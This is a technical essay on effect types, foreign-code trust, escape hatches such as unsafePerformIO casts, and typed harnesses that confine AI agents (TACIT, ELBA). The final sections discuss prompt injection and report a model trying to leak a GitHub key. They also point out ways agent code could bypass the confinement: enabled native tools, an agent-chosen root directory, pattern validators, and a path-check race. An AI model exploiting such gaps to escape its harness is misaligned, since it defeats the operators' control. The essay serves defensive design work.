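OCaml 5 was the first version of OCaml with effect handlers. Its runtime captures the frames between an operation and its handler so that the handler can resume them, but it cannot capture C frames. If OCaml code calls C, the C code calls back into OCaml, and the callback performs an operation, a handler outside the C call never receives it, and the runtime raises an exception for an unhandled effect.

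The shop could run into this with its dummy billing service. Suppose it writes the dummy as a handler and runs `forEachPending(settle)` inside it. The handler surrounds each refund request in the source code, but at run time a C frame separates the request from the handler, and the program fails instead of returning a pretend receipt. This doesn't violate any guarantee of OCaml's type checker, because OCaml's function types don't list effects. A language with effect types could not simply copy the arrangement, because it removes a label on the assumption that a handler answers the requests. It would have to reject such callbacks or require a handler inside each one.

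Exceptions have similar problems. When C code calls a Haskell function that ends with an exception, the behaviour is undefined, so the programmer has to catch the exception in Haskell and pass it to C as ordinary data. In Rust, the programmer chooses a calling convention for each block of imports, which fixes how the two languages pass arguments and results. Rust's *External blocks* lists a "C-unwind" convention alongside "C", and the two behave differently when the called function unwinds (abandons stack frames after an error). Choosing between them amounts to labelling a single control effect by hand.

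### Memory corruption

Memory corruption can affect anything in the process, whereas a missing label or a lost exception only concerns code that has something to do with the import. Suppose the shop imports a C library that shrinks product photos, and gives it an empty effect set because the library is meant to do nothing else. But a malformed photo makes the library write past the end of a buffer, over an address that the program later jumps to. An attacker who designs the photo carefully may be able to replace that address with the address of the code that issues refunds.

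No function in the source code calls refund at that point, and every label describes its function as written. The proof of effect soundness doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each step of the program follows the rules of the language. So no function in the process, even one that never handles photos, can be assumed to leave the provider's ledger unchanged just because it lacks the Billing label.

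Kumar states this limit for Vx. Safe code needs a right to open a file through the standard library, but this guarantee holds only outside trusted code and while the program is memory safe. A memory bug in a C function can do anything the process can do.

An import with the wrong argument types can corrupt memory even when the C code has no bug, because the caller and the C function may use different locations or sizes for the same value. C functions with a variable number of arguments are especially risky. Rust's documentation warns against marking one safe unless it ignores the extra arguments, since callers could pass the wrong number or the wrong types. A faulty Rust declaration can do damage even if no code calls the function, because the compiler may apply assumptions from one declaration to another.

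*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined 186 memory-safety bugs in Rust projects, including every one with an entry in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities by the end of 2020. All but one required unsafe code somewhere, and the exception was a compiler bug. This suggests that Rust's checks mostly work where they apply, though the study covers only reported bugs and Rust projects have changed a good deal since. Unsafe code includes direct use of memory addresses within Rust as well as foreign calls, so the figure doesn't show how many of the bugs involved C. Many of the 186 were also fairly mild, because a function wrongly offered as safe made a memory error possible but didn't cause one by itself.

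### Unknown code without access to memory

Calling code that nobody has read is much less dangerous if that code cannot reach into memory at will. In *Reasoning about External Calls*, Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025) study a trusted module that calls unknown and possibly hostile code in a memory-safe object-oriented language. Their example happens to be a shop too. The shop has an account, and the account has a balance and a key. Code with access to the account can pay money in, but taking money out also requires the key. In simplified form, a sale works like this:

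```
buy(buyer, item) =
  old = account.balance
  buyer.pay(account, item.price)
  if account.balance == old + item.price
    then send(buyer, item)
    else buyer.tell("payment missing")
```

The shop has neither the code for `pay` nor a description of it. The shop passes its own account to the buyer, and `pay` is supposed to increase the balance but might empty the account instead.

Drossopoulou and colleagues show that it cannot, on three conditions. First, before the sale, the buyer must have no way to reach the key by following references from one object to another, even through other outside objects. The shop's module must also never hand a key to outside code, and nobody may be able to withdraw money without one. The specification of buy then looks like this:

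```
before:  the key is protected from the buyer,  and  account.balance = b
after:   account.balance ≥ b
```

They provide a logic for proving such specifications, prove that it is sound, and check the proof of the shop example in Coq. The argument needs no assumptions about pay itself, because the capabilities pay can obtain limit what it can do.

The conditions apply to the whole trusted module, and one carelessly written method can break them. In one version of the module, a method called set lets anybody replace an account's key. A buyer could create a new key, set it on the account and withdraw the money, even though the withdrawal method correctly checks the key. Two other versions are secure. One allows the key to be set only once, and the other requires the current key before it can be changed.

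The guarantee also lasts only for the call to buy, including any calls made within it, because the code that called buy may hold the key and use it afterwards. Since buy is a public method, outside code may also call it when the buyer already has the key, and the specification then guarantees nothing about the balance.

This result limits how far a balance can fall, as well as which calls can be made. It can do so because the account is an object inside the program and the module contains all the code that can alter it. The same reasoning does not apply to the payment provider's ledger, which is not such an object. The bound also depends on the buyer's existing access, so if the buyer already holds an open file, pay can write to it.

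The argument does not hold for a C library in the same process, because it relies on a language that prevents outside code from inventing an object's address or reading its private fields. C code can do both, so a C function could find the shop's key by searching memory. Drossopoulou and colleagues point out that the underlying platform could provide the protection instead of the language, and their method would then also work between languages.

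### Checks at the boundary

A compiler can check foreign code if the code is in a form it can read. Vx lets programmers embed short blocks of MLIR, a format that compilers use for code they are translating into machine code. Outside unsafe code, such a block may take and return only numbers and may not change the program's variables. It may use only operations on a list of those with a defined result for every input. The list includes ordinary addition but not loading a value from an address. With this check, the import rule again has a premise about the body. However, Kumar reports a bug in the check, which examines only the first operation on each line, so a block with two operations on one line could load from an address without being marked unsafe.

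Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, has an attribute called nonblocking, a kind of effect annotation for functions that must never wait, such as those that feed sound to a loudspeaker. Clang can check the body of a nonblocking function and warn if it allocates memory or calls a function that might wait. For a function in a separately compiled library, Clang has only the declaration, so the programmer has to trust the attribute, as with any import. Most foreign code arrives already compiled, and the remaining way to check it is to observe it as it runs.

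RealtimeSanitizer, a companion tool to Clang, tests the attribute at run time. It intercepts calls to functions that may wait, including those that allocate memory or take a lock, and reports an error if one occurs while a nonblocking function is running. This can expose a false attribute on a library whose source is unavailable. But it only covers the paths the run takes, so a library that rarely takes a lock will probably pass. It also misses waiting that doesn't go through an intercepted function, such as a loop that keeps checking a variable until another part of the program changes it.

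The shop could build a similar tool for refunds by intercepting the provider's refund function and reporting any call from code without the `Billing` label. It would catch a mislabelled import that calls this function, but not a library that contacts the provider's server directly.

A contract is a more flexible kind of run-time check, a condition attached to a function at the border between two components. When the condition fails, the system reports which component is at fault. *Effectful Software Contracts* (Moy, Dimoulas and Felleisen, 2024) extends contracts to effects in a language with effect handlers. Like a handler, a contract can respond to the requests that a function makes as it runs. The shop could put a contract on emailRefusal that raises an error if the function requests a refund. The paper proves that contracts cannot unduly interfere with the program they monitor, which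 matters because a check that can itself perform effects might otherwise change the program's result.

Such a contract can check more than an effect label can. It could allow refunds up to 500 cents, or one refund for each order, because it has access to the actual arguments and can keep a record of earlier requests. But it checks only requests made through the language's own effect mechanism, and a C function that opens a network connection makes no such request.

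*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (2024) covers programs in which one part is verified and the rest might be hostile. F* is a language in which programmers can prove detailed properties of their code. The paper's system, SCIO*, links a verified program with unverified code, and the paper's example is a small web server. The verified program's types include conditions on past input and output, such as which files are open. The unverified code's types have no such conditions, so SCIO* turns the verified program's assumptions into contracts and checks them whenever control passes between the two.

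A check made when unverified code returns can come too late, since the code may already have deleted a file. SCIO* therefore also gives the unverified code a gateway library, which records each operation and checks it against an access policy before carrying it out. Andrici, Hriţcu and their co-authors prove in F* that the combined program's whole trace satisfies a stated property, whatever the unverified code tries to do.

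For the shop, the policy might be that no refund goes out before a claim is approved. The trace would obey this policy whatever code a plug-in contained. The policy is stronger than an effect label because it constrains the order and arguments of operations, and it doesn't rely on the plug-in's author to annotate the code correctly. However, every operation has to be checked at run time, so a plug-in that would break the policy fails while a customer is using the shop instead of at compile time.

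The proof requires that the unverified code cannot reach the outside any other way. In SCIO* that code is also written in a subset of F*, so the language can block the other routes. A C library could bypass the gateway and make system calls directly, so something outside the language, such as an operating-system sandbox, must stop it.

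## Escape hatches and modules declared safe

Most typed languages have escape hatches, which let code perform an effect that its type does not show. Even if the shop labels every C function correctly, a function with an empty effect set could still use an escape hatch to issue refunds.

### Hiding an effect in Haskell

Haskell's best-known escape hatch is a library function with the type

```
unsafePerformIO :: IO a -> a
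```

It takes an action that may do input or output, runs it, and returns the result as an ordinary value. The shop could use it to hide a refund:

```
courtesyRefund :: Order -> Receipt
courtesyRefund order = unsafePerformIO (refund order 500)
```

This type has no IO in it, so the compiler treats courtesyRefund as a pure function and may merge or drop calls to it. It may do the same with a C function wrongly imported as pure. *Safe Haskell*, a 2012 paper by Terei, Mazières and colleagues on closing such loopholes, treats a pure foreign import as essentially a use of unsafePerformIO.

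One might expect the damage to stop at effects, but unsafePerformIO also breaks the rest of the type system. The function's own documentation, Hackage's *GHC IO Unsafe*, demonstrates this with a mutable reference. The following program works the same way:

```
cell :: IORef [a]
cell = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])

main = do
  writeIORef cell [500]
  text <- readIORef cell
  putStrLn text
```

`IORef [a]` is the type of a memory cell that holds a list with elements of type `a`. The action `newIORef []` creates a cell holding an empty list, which fits any element type, so the cell can be for numbers or for characters. Normally a program has to run the action first, by writing `ref <- newIORef []`, and from then on `ref` has one fixed element type. `unsafePerformIO` removes this step. The definition of `cell` looks pure, and Haskell allows a pure definition to have every type that fits it,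 so `cell` can be used as both a number cell and a character cell. But only one cell exists when the program runs. The program writes a number into it and reads the number back as text. Every line passes the type checker, but the program is likely to crash.

A few more lines turn this into a cast from any type to any other:

```
cast :: a -> b
cast x = unsafePerformIO (do
  writeIORef cell [x]
  ys <- readIORef cell
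  return (head ys))
```

The value x goes into the cell with type a and comes out with type b. The compiler must not copy the definition of `cell` into both places, since each copy would then create its own cell. A program with this function can use a number as a memory address, or a piece of text as the capability for the shop's payment account. Effect soundness then fails for the whole program, as it does when a C library corrupts memory.

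OCaml also has mutable references, but its value restriction prevents this trick by allowing a newly created cell only one element type. A reply to Rendel (2012) in the mailing-list thread *puzzling polymorphism behavior (7.0.3 windows)* points out that Haskell can do without this rule because it is pure, but that this reasoning fails when unsafePerformIO is used.

### Casts, reflection and accidental hatches

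Many languages offer unchecked casts directly. In Scala, a cast can remove a capability from a function's type:

```
val f: () ->{shop} Receipt = () => shop.refund(order, 500)
val g = f.asInstanceOf[() -> Receipt]
```

Both names refer to the same function, which issues a refund when called, but the type of g has an empty capture set. Capture sets exist only during type checking, so a run-time check would not help.

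Reflection lets a program inspect and use its own parts as it runs. For example, code can look up a method by a name stored as text and call it. If the text is "refund", the program issues a refund, but the type checker can determine only that the name is text, which the program may have read from a file. Haskell has a more limited form, in which a type can have a run-time description and a cast succeeds if two descriptions match. Terei and colleagues point out that a false description permits casts between arbitrary types. The compiler can generate these descriptions, but at the time of their paper programmers could also write them by hand.

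Some escape hatches are accidental. Terei and colleagues describe a module that exports a list type which accepts only numbers above a fixed minimum. Other code could get around this with a Haskell extension that copies operations from an existing type to a renamed version of it. The code renamed the integer type, reversed the ordering on the renamed version, built a list under that ordering, and used a copied operation to convert it back to a list of ordinary integers. The resulting list had a minimum of 1 but contained −5 and 0. If a shop had relied on such a module to enforce a refund limit, code could have bypassed the limit without anyone writing a cast.

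### A cache that looks pure

Language designers keep these features because some useful functions need them. Suppose the shop has a slow function that works out the tax on an order. It is pure, and the program often calls it on the same order. A memoisation cache speeds this up by storing each answer the first time and looking it up afterwards. Scala's *Safe Mode* has this example, slightly shortened here:

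```
@assumeSafe
class Memoized[A, B](f: A -> B):
  @untrackedCaptures
  private val table = HashMap[A, B]()
  def apply(x: A) = table.getOrElseUpdate(x, f(x))
```

The parameter `f` must be a pure function from `A` to `B`. Calling `apply(x)` returns the answer stored for `x` if there is one. Otherwise it computes `f(x)`, stores the answer and returns it. The annotation `@untrackedCaptures` makes the compiler ignore the cache's table when it works out capture sets.

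Without that annotation, the compiler would correctly record that the cache changes memory. It would then reject the cached version wherever code requires a pure tax function, even though that version returns the same answers as the original. The shop wants the type to describe what callers can observe, and they cannot observe the table.

Haskell's ByteString library, which stores text as packed bytes, also uses unsafePerformIO behind a pure interface. Even ordinary Haskell programs depend on hidden changes to memory, because Haskell postpones a computation until the program needs its value and then overwrites the postponed computation with that value. Terei and colleagues compare this overwriting to what the libraries do, except that it is implemented in the compiler and runtime.

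### Semantic typing

If the compiler ignores the table, someone has to show that the pure type of `apply` is correct. That claim is a proof obligation, a statement that must be true for the program to be safe but that the compiler does not check. Stating it requires defining what it means for code to have a type without passing the type checker.

Semantic typing provides one. A function belongs to a type if it behaves as the type demands, whatever its code looks like. Take the expression `if 1 < 2 then 500 else "none"`. A typical checker rejects it because the branches have different types, but it always produces a whole number, so semantically it belongs to Int. In general, writing ⟦T⟧ for the values that belong to T:

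```
v ∈ ⟦Int⟧      if   v is a whole number
g ∈ ⟦A → B⟧    if   for every a ∈ ⟦A⟧,
                    running g(a) never causes undefined behaviour,
                    and any result is in ⟦B⟧
```

For a pure function type, g must also always return the same result for the same argument and make no change that other code can detect. The definition doesn't refer to g's source code, so it applies equally to checked code, code with casts, and machine code from a C compiler.

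Rust lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe`, use memory there in ways the compiler cannot check, and wrap the block in a function that anyone can call. RustBelt (Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer, 2018) uses semantic typing to deal with such code. It defines the meaning of each type in an idealised version of Rust as a logical condition on values and the memory they control. It then proves that every typing rule holds under these meanings, so any code that passes the checker belongs semantically to its type.

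Typing rules can't verify the remaining libraries, which contain unsafe code. Cell, for example, lets a program change its contents through a shared reference, which Rust normally forbids. The researchers defined the meaning of the type Cell to allow this as long as all the sharing stays within one thread, and proved that each of Cell's functions conforms to that definition. Because the checked code and the libraries satisfy the same kind of condition, the proofs combine to show that a program built from both has no undefined behaviour. The proofs are machine-checked in Coq, but they cover hand-translated versions of the libraries, and a library outside the study needs a new proof.

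In *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis*, Xu (2025) states what such a proof must show for a single function. A safe Rust function is sound if no program that calls it can have undefined behaviour, as long as any other unsafe code in the program is inside functions that are also sound. Testing cannot establish this, because the condition covers every possible caller, including those not yet written. For types with internal state, Xu adds a safety invariant, a condition that every valid value of the type must satisfy. Each function belonging to the type may rely on the invariant and must preserve it.

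### The cache's proof obligation

The cache can be checked in this way, although it must satisfy a stronger condition than absence of undefined behaviour. It has to be indistinguishable from f:

```
for every x, at every point in the run:   apply(x) = f(x)
```

The invariant is that every entry in the table pairs some x with f(x). A new table is empty, so the invariant holds at the start. Suppose it holds before a call to `apply(x)`. If the table has an entry for x, `apply` returns the stored answer, which is correct by the invariant, and leaves the table unchanged. Otherwise, `apply` computes f(x), stores it and returns it, so the new entry is correct too. The table is private, so no other code can alter it between calls. By induction, every call returns f(x).

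The argument only works if f always gives the same answer for the same input, since otherwise "f(x)" does not stand for a single value. If f converted a price at today's exchange rate, the cache would keep returning the price converted at the first call's rate, even after the rate changed. If f issued refunds, a second refund for the same order would never go out. The type `A -> B` is meant to exclude such functions because a function of that type can hold no capabilities, so the type checker does some of the checking that the programmer writing the cache would otherwise have to do.

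Some of the conditions are easy to overlook. The table compares keys using type A's definition of equality. If the shop's orders are equal whenever their order numbers match, and somebody edits an order's price, the cache returns the tax on the old price. Terei and colleagues mention that programmers expect a pure interface to be safe for several threads to use at once, but Scala's ordinary HashMap is not designed for simultaneous updates. The cache as written therefore needs a lock or a different table in a program with more than one thread.

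A later change can also break the proof, even if `apply` stays the same. If somebody adds a method `remember(x, y)` that lets callers put their own answers into the table, the invariant no longer holds, and neither does the conclusion about `apply`.

### Safe, Trustworthy and Unsafe modules

Safe Haskell, an extension that GHC has included since version 7.2, confines escape hatches by sorting modules into three classes. GHC checks that a Safe module uses only features that cannot hide an effect or bypass another module's restrictions on access to its data. A Trustworthy module may use any feature, but its author claims that other code cannot misuse what it exports. All other modules are Unsafe. The idea of an unsafe module with a safe interface is older, and Terei and colleagues credit the research language Modula-3 as an inspiration.

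A Safe module may import only trusted modules. A module is trusted if GHC has checked it as Safe and all its imports are trusted, or if its author has labelled it Trustworthy. The author of a Trustworthy module can decline responsibility for particular imports by marking them with the keyword `safe`, and GHC then checks that those modules are trusted.

The Safe language bans unsafePerformIO and requires every foreign import to have an IO type. It does not limit IO itself, so a Safe program whose type includes IO can delete all of a user's files. Terei and colleagues chose this deliberately because different applications need different security policies, which programmers are supposed to build as libraries. The shop could define a new type of action for plug-ins and export only one operation for it, a refund of up to 500 cents. If the shop requires each plug-in to be a Safe module that exports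 a single action of this type, the plug-in can perform no other operation. Without Safe Haskell, the plug-in's author could bypass the limit with unsafePerformIO or a false import.

The policy library might contain a helper function, for the shop's own use, that turns any IO action into a plug-in action. This function breaks no typing rule, so if the author gave its module no label, GHC would classify the module as Safe and plug-ins could import it. The author has to label the module Unsafe to prevent this.

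Anybody can label a module Trustworthy, including the author of a malicious plug-in. A user compiling an untrusted module can require it to be Safe, but it may still import modules labelled Trustworthy. According to GHC's current manual page, *Safe Haskell*, the user can therefore turn on package trust, which accepts a Trustworthy module only if the user has approved its package. This option is off by default. In the first version of Safe Haskell it was always on, and libraries with Safe modules failed to compile for people who had not approved the right packages, most of whom had no interest in Safe Haskell.

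Terei and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that they have closed every loophole, citing GHC's complexity. They expected a fix that would let Safe modules use the extension behind the faulty list of numbers, but GHC still bans it there because module authors may forget the annotations that prevent the trick.

### Scala's safe mode

Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* introduces a similar subset of Scala, called safe mode, as an experimental feature for code that nobody has reviewed, such as code written by AI agents. Four of its six restrictions remove ways to drop a capability from a type. Safe code may not use unchecked casts or pattern matches, the module caps.unsafe, annotations such as @unchecked that switch off a check, or runtime reflection. The fifth restriction requires capture checking to be on, including for changes to memory. The sixth allows safe code to use a global object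 only if that object is also safe.

An object meets this last condition if it compiles in safe mode or if its author marks it with @assumeSafe, as in the cache. The marked code is outside safe mode and may use any feature, and its author has to verify it, either informally or with a machine-checked proof. The annotation @rejectSafe hides an individual dangerous method from safe code while leaving the rest of the object available. In Safe Haskell, an author would normally split the module in two to do this. Terei and colleagues considered labelling individual functions, which would have been easier for existing libraries to adopt, but decided that doing so would change the language too much.

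The compiler has its own list of what safe code may use from the standard library. It includes most of Scala's core package but not the global print functions. It also includes Java's Class type, without its reflection methods.

Objects that safe code receives as parameters may come from any module, safe or not. If the shop passes an agent's code an account object, safe mode ensures that the types record this access, but the shop has to decide which methods the object offers.

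Safe code can also throw exceptions, even though an exception can carry information out of a function. Scala allows this because almost any code can fail, for instance by dividing by zero or running out of memory, and recording every possible failure in types would be impractical. Callers can wrap untrusted code in Try, which turns an exception into an ordinary value they can inspect.

The @assumeSafe annotation can make two different claims. For the cache, the author claims that callers cannot observe any side effect. Scala's documentation also puts the annotation on an object called CheckedMailer, which asks the user for confirmation and then sends an email. Sending the email is the object's purpose, so the author can only be claiming that this side effect is acceptable. The signature in the example names no capability, so a function that calls CheckedMailer would count as pure. If someone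 put that function into the memoisation cache, a second identical email would never go out, even though both modules satisfy the claims their authors had in mind. A module's author can avoid this by requiring a capability as a parameter or by adding a `uses` clause, which, as Odersky and colleagues explain, declares the global capabilities that an object depends on.

The capability-tracking system underlying Scala's safe mode has machine-checked soundness proofs. Odersky and colleagues leave open a semantic proof that safe mode as a whole provides its guarantees, but they cite RustBelt as evidence that a boundary of this kind can be proved sound.

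### How much code rests on trust

Terei and colleagues sorted the modules of base, GHC's standard library, and had to mark 59 of them (66%) Trustworthy. GHC could check another 23 as Safe. They split five into safe and unsafe parts and left three Unsafe. A high share of trusted code is to be expected because base contains the lowest layers of the language. But almost every Haskell program uses base, so checked code usually depends on a lot of unchecked code.

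Terei and colleagues also compiled over 14,000 modules from Hackage, the public archive of Haskell packages, and GHC classified 27% of them as Safe. When they kept the bans on language extensions but let modules import anything, 83% of packages compiled. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts modules and the other counts packages, but the second suggests that many modules failed because of what they imported. Some common modules in base still exported a few unsafe functions at the time, which made everything that imported them Unsafe. These figures are from 2012 and are weak evidence about Haskell packages today.

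Research on Rust has concentrated on faults. Xu and colleagues studied memory-safety bugs up to 2020 and sorted the typical causes into three groups. In the first, Rust's automatic clean-up freed memory that unsafe code was still using or had already freed. In the second, a function was declared safe although safe code could use it to cause undefined behaviour. In the third, generic code, which is written to work for many types, contained unsafe code that was correct for only some of them. The compiler cannot check whether a function containing unsafe code is safe to call, so it relies on the programmer's declaration.

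*YUGA* (Nitin, Mulhern and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for one kind of false annotation, wrong lifetimes in Rust. Lifetimes are the parts of a function's type that record how long a reference stays valid. On a set of known vulnerabilities, 87.5% of the tool's reports were correct. On 372 Rust libraries, it produced 85 reports. Three were exploitable vulnerabilities, and the other 82 were weaknesses that nobody could exploit at the time but that might become vulnerabilities as the code changed. So serious faults of this kind seem to be rare, at least among those the tool can detect.

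Nitin and colleagues also report that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in RustSec, a public database for Rust, rose from 22 in 2018 to 91 in 2022, and that most came from unsafe code. Rust became much more popular over the same period, so the rise does not show that its libraries got worse.

None of these studies measures how often a trusted declaration is false. The Haskell figures are counts of declarations that were not checked for correctness, and the Rust studies count faults but not correct declarations. Combining them into an error rate would be a mistake.

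### One false annotation

A wrong lifetime can affect code far from the mistake. Nitin and colleagues give an example of this form:

```
fn pack<'a, 'b>(name: &'a String, address: &'b String)
    -> Parcel<'a>
```

The labels `'a` and `'b` stand for how long each reference stays valid. According to this signature, the parcel depends on the name. Suppose it actually contains a raw pointer to the address. Rust does not track the lifetimes of raw pointers, so the compiler accepts the body of `pack`, and it checks callers only against the signature. A caller that complies with the signature can therefore free the address while still using the parcel, and the program compiles. If unsafe code later follows the pointer, it reads memory that may by then contain something else.

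False effect annotations spread in a similar way. Suppose the shop has a function that turns a receipt into text, and its author has declared it pure and safe. Later somebody changes it to also email each receipt to the accountant, but doesn't update the declaration.

```
formatReceipt : Receipt → Text               declared, now false
dailyReport   : List Receipt → Text          inferred, now false
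closeDay      : Shop →{FileWrite} Unit       inferred, now false
```

The function dailyReport calls formatReceipt on each receipt, and closeDay writes the report to a file. All three now send emails, but none has the label Email. The rule for calls takes the union of the known effects, so a label missing from formatReceipt is also missing from every direct or indirect caller that does not acquire it some other way. The compiler applies each rule correctly but reports no error, because nothing it can read contradicts the declaration.

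The mistake can also undermine code that somebody has proved correct. The memoisation cache requires a pure function, and the compiler now accepts dailyReport as one. If the shop asks for the same report twice, the second request sends no emails. A reviewer who checks the cache's proof will find no error in it, because the proof is valid for any pure f and dailyReport has the type of a pure function.

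A bug of this sort is hard to notice but easier to trace. If the rest of the program is in a safe subset, the cause must be in a module that somebody declared safe, or in the compiler, the runtime or foreign code. Once the declaration of formatReceipt includes Email, the compiler reports an error wherever code that requires a pure function gets one that sends emails. A Haskell user who has enabled package trust can also stop trusting the package, after which Safe modules that depend on its Trustworthy code no longer compile.

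## Typed harnesses for AI agents

Two systems from 2026 have an AI agent's model write a typed program instead of issuing tool calls one at a time, and they run the program only if it passes a type checker. TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, uses Scala with tracked capabilities. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, which uses Haskell.

Such a program is unusually hard to trust because nobody reviews it before it runs, and the model that wrote it may have read hostile instructions planted in a web page, an email or a file (an attack called prompt injection). Both systems rely on a type checker and a gateway library to limit the damage the program can do.

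### One snippet, from the model to the disk

Suppose the shop keeps customers' letters in a private folder and wants its agent to summarise letter 1182. Another company runs the model behind the agent, and the shop doesn't want that company to read the letter. The agent reaches TACIT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, and sends it Scala code as the argument of a tool call. The first attempt might be

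```
requestFileSystem("/shop/claims") {
  val letter = readClassified("/shop/claims/private/1182.txt")
  letter.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

Here `readClassified` returns a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper around text that agent code cannot open. Its method `map` applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result, but accepts only pure functions. Printing requires a capability, so the compiler finds a function of type `String ->{io} Unit` where `map` needs `String -> Unit`, and rejects the whole snippet before any of it runs. In one of their tests, Odersky and colleagues caught a model trying this with the key to a GitHub account. The error message goes back to the model, which can try again:

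```
requestFileSystem("/shop/claims") {
  val letter  = readClassified("/shop/claims/private/1182.txt")
  val summary = chat(letter.map(t => "Summarise this: " + t))
  writeClassified("/shop/claims/private/1182-sum.txt", summary)
}
```

This version compiles because the function inside `map` only joins two pieces of text. A Scala session then runs the snippet, and the gateway library handles the file access and the model call. `requestFileSystem` creates a file-system capability for the folder. `readClassified` checks that the file is in a location marked as classified, reads it through the operating system and wraps the text. `chat` sends the text to a second language model, which the shop trusts with private data, and wraps the reply. `writeClassified` saves the summary, and the capability expires at the end of the block.

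If the agent later prints the summary, TACIT shows the real text on the user's terminal and gives the model only the string "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". The wrapper also persists between snippets, so the agent can compute the summary's length in a later snippet, but the result is a `Classified[Int]`.

The library's own code may use Java's file and network functions freely, so its signatures are trusted annotations, much like the import declaration for a C function.

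### Three requirements on the harness

Odersky and colleagues derive TACIT's guarantees from three requirements. Capability safety means that code cannot forge a capability, and that its need for one is always tracked. Capability completeness means that every effect relevant to safety requires a capability, apart from those the harness can contain at run time, such as exceptions. Local purity means that a type can limit a particular computation to certain capabilities, or to none.

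The letter stays private only if all three properties hold. Without capability safety, the agent could make up the access token that opens a Classified value. Without completeness, it could bypass the wrapper and read the letter through an untracked function. Without local purity, a function passed to `map` could call `println`.

Capability safety and local purity depend mainly on the type checker and safe mode. Completeness depends more on how TACIT is installed, because it usually runs next to an agent that already has its own tools for files, shell commands and web pages. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's documentation, recommends disabling these tools and lists five to block for the coding agent Claude Code. If they stay enabled, the agent can read a file with its ordinary file reader, without the Scala compiler checking the request.

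TACIT's trusted base consists of the compiler, runtime, gateway library and optional local model. Its designers treat everything else as hostile, including the cloud model, which they assume may be cooperating fully with an attacker. In practice, the trusted base at first also included a validator that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. According to lampepfl, this validator enforced safe mode in March 2026 because the compiler's own version was still under development. Anyone who wrapped a Java database library for agents had to add patterns blocking its direct use. Unlike a typing rule, a pattern list works only if its writers anticipate each way around the gateway. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of later documentation, describes a version that keeps the validator and adds the compiler's safe mode, switched on by default.

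### ELBA: a type for each call to a model

TACIT checks code that an agent sends from outside. In ELBA, the developer's own program is in Haskell too, and calls the model through an ordinary function:

```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions the model may use, `Prompt` is the request, and `t` is the result type the surrounding program needs. When the program reaches this call, ELBA asks the model for a Haskell expression of type `t`. If the expression fails to typecheck, ELBA sends the error back to the model. If it typechecks, ELBA runs it and returns the result.

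The result type therefore sets the model's permissions. For an online calculator, `t` could be `Int`. If a visitor asks the calculator to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, the model might write a program that does both. ELBA would reject that program because the deletion would give it an IO type.

Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes to the bibliography file must come from DBLP, an online index of computer science papers. They define a new type of action, `BibIO`, with only three operations, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. The fetch operation returns a `Trusted Bib`, which only the library can construct. The append operation accepts only values of this type. The agent can sort and filter entries with any pure code, but it cannot write an entry from memory.

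A program written by the model can itself call `agent`, for instance to look at one search result before deciding what to do next. This call is inside a `BibIO` program, so the sub-agent's code must also be a `BibIO` program. A parent can give a sub-agent a stricter type but not a looser one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this arrangement loses nothing. In simplified form, for a typed language L and a result type t:

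```
If    every program of type t in L has property P
then  every program of type t in L + agent has property P
```

P is any property of the set of traces a program can produce, where a trace lists the tool calls in a run that have an observable side effect. The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary L function that requests code from the model, typechecks it and runs it. The generated code may contain further `agent` calls, so the proof needs a limit on how deeply they nest. At depth 0 the replacement returns a failure value, and at depth n+1 it uses only replacements already defined for smaller depths. The result is a normal L program with the same type and the same traces, so P holds for it. The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so P holds even if the model is malicious. But P covers only tool calls, so the theorem has the same limit as effect soundness.

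### Types, run-time checks and assumptions

At each gateway function, the type checker guards against some risks, the library's run-time code guards against others, and the rest are assumed not to occur.

| Function | Type checker | Run-time code | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requestFileSystem` (TACIT) | The capability stays inside the block | Each path lies under the chosen root | Somebody has limited the choice of root |
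| `//` (ELBA) | A new Path comes only from an existing one | The new path stays inside the old one's folder | The folder does not change after the check |
| `appendToBibFile` (ELBA) | The entry is a `Trusted Bib` | | DBLP's entry is correct |
| `httpPost` (TACIT) | The caller holds a network capability | The host is on the list | The host does what the request asks |
| `cancelReservation` (TACIT's benchmark port) | Text goes in, a Reservation comes out | The reply has the expected fields | The airline has cancelled the booking |
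| `chat` (TACIT) | Classified text in gives classified text out | The operator has configured a model | The model remembers nothing between calls |

The signature of `requestFileSystem` is

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (op: FileSystem^ => T)(using IOCapability): T
```

The compiler prevents the result of type T from holding the file-system capability. The `IOCapability` requirement also keeps the function out of `map`, where an agent could otherwise open a file and copy a secret into it. But `root` and every path are plain text, so a snippet that tries to open `/etc/passwd` inside a block for `/shop/claims` compiles. The library stops it with an exception when it runs.

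The agent's own code chooses `root`, so this check restricts a hostile agent only if something limits that choice. The March 2026 settings listed by lampepfl include no such limit. The later version described by Glama has one, `allowedRoots`, which defaults to the server's working directory. That version also resolves symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) before comparing paths. The Scala types did not have to change for this, so they could not show on their own whether an agent was confined to one folder or could access the whole disk.

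In ELBA, the developer calls `evalRIO` with a root directory, and the agent's code receives a `Path`, an object that only the library can create. The operator `//` narrows it, as in `root // "input.txt"`. `readRIO` accepts a `Path` but not text, so `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` does not compile. The expression `root // "../../etc/passwd"` compiles, but `//` rejects it at run time after following any links. If another program replaces a folder with a link between that check and the read, `readRIO` may open a different file from the one checked, unless it resolves the path again. Zhou and colleagues present `Path` as a design and report no measurements for it.

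Network access in TACIT is coarser than the shop's label Billing. One capability covers both fetching a page and, in the later version, sending a DELETE request. The agent's code also supplies the list of hosts, and the operator's list is optional.

The function `cancelReservation` comes from TACIT's version of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline and retail customers:

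```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

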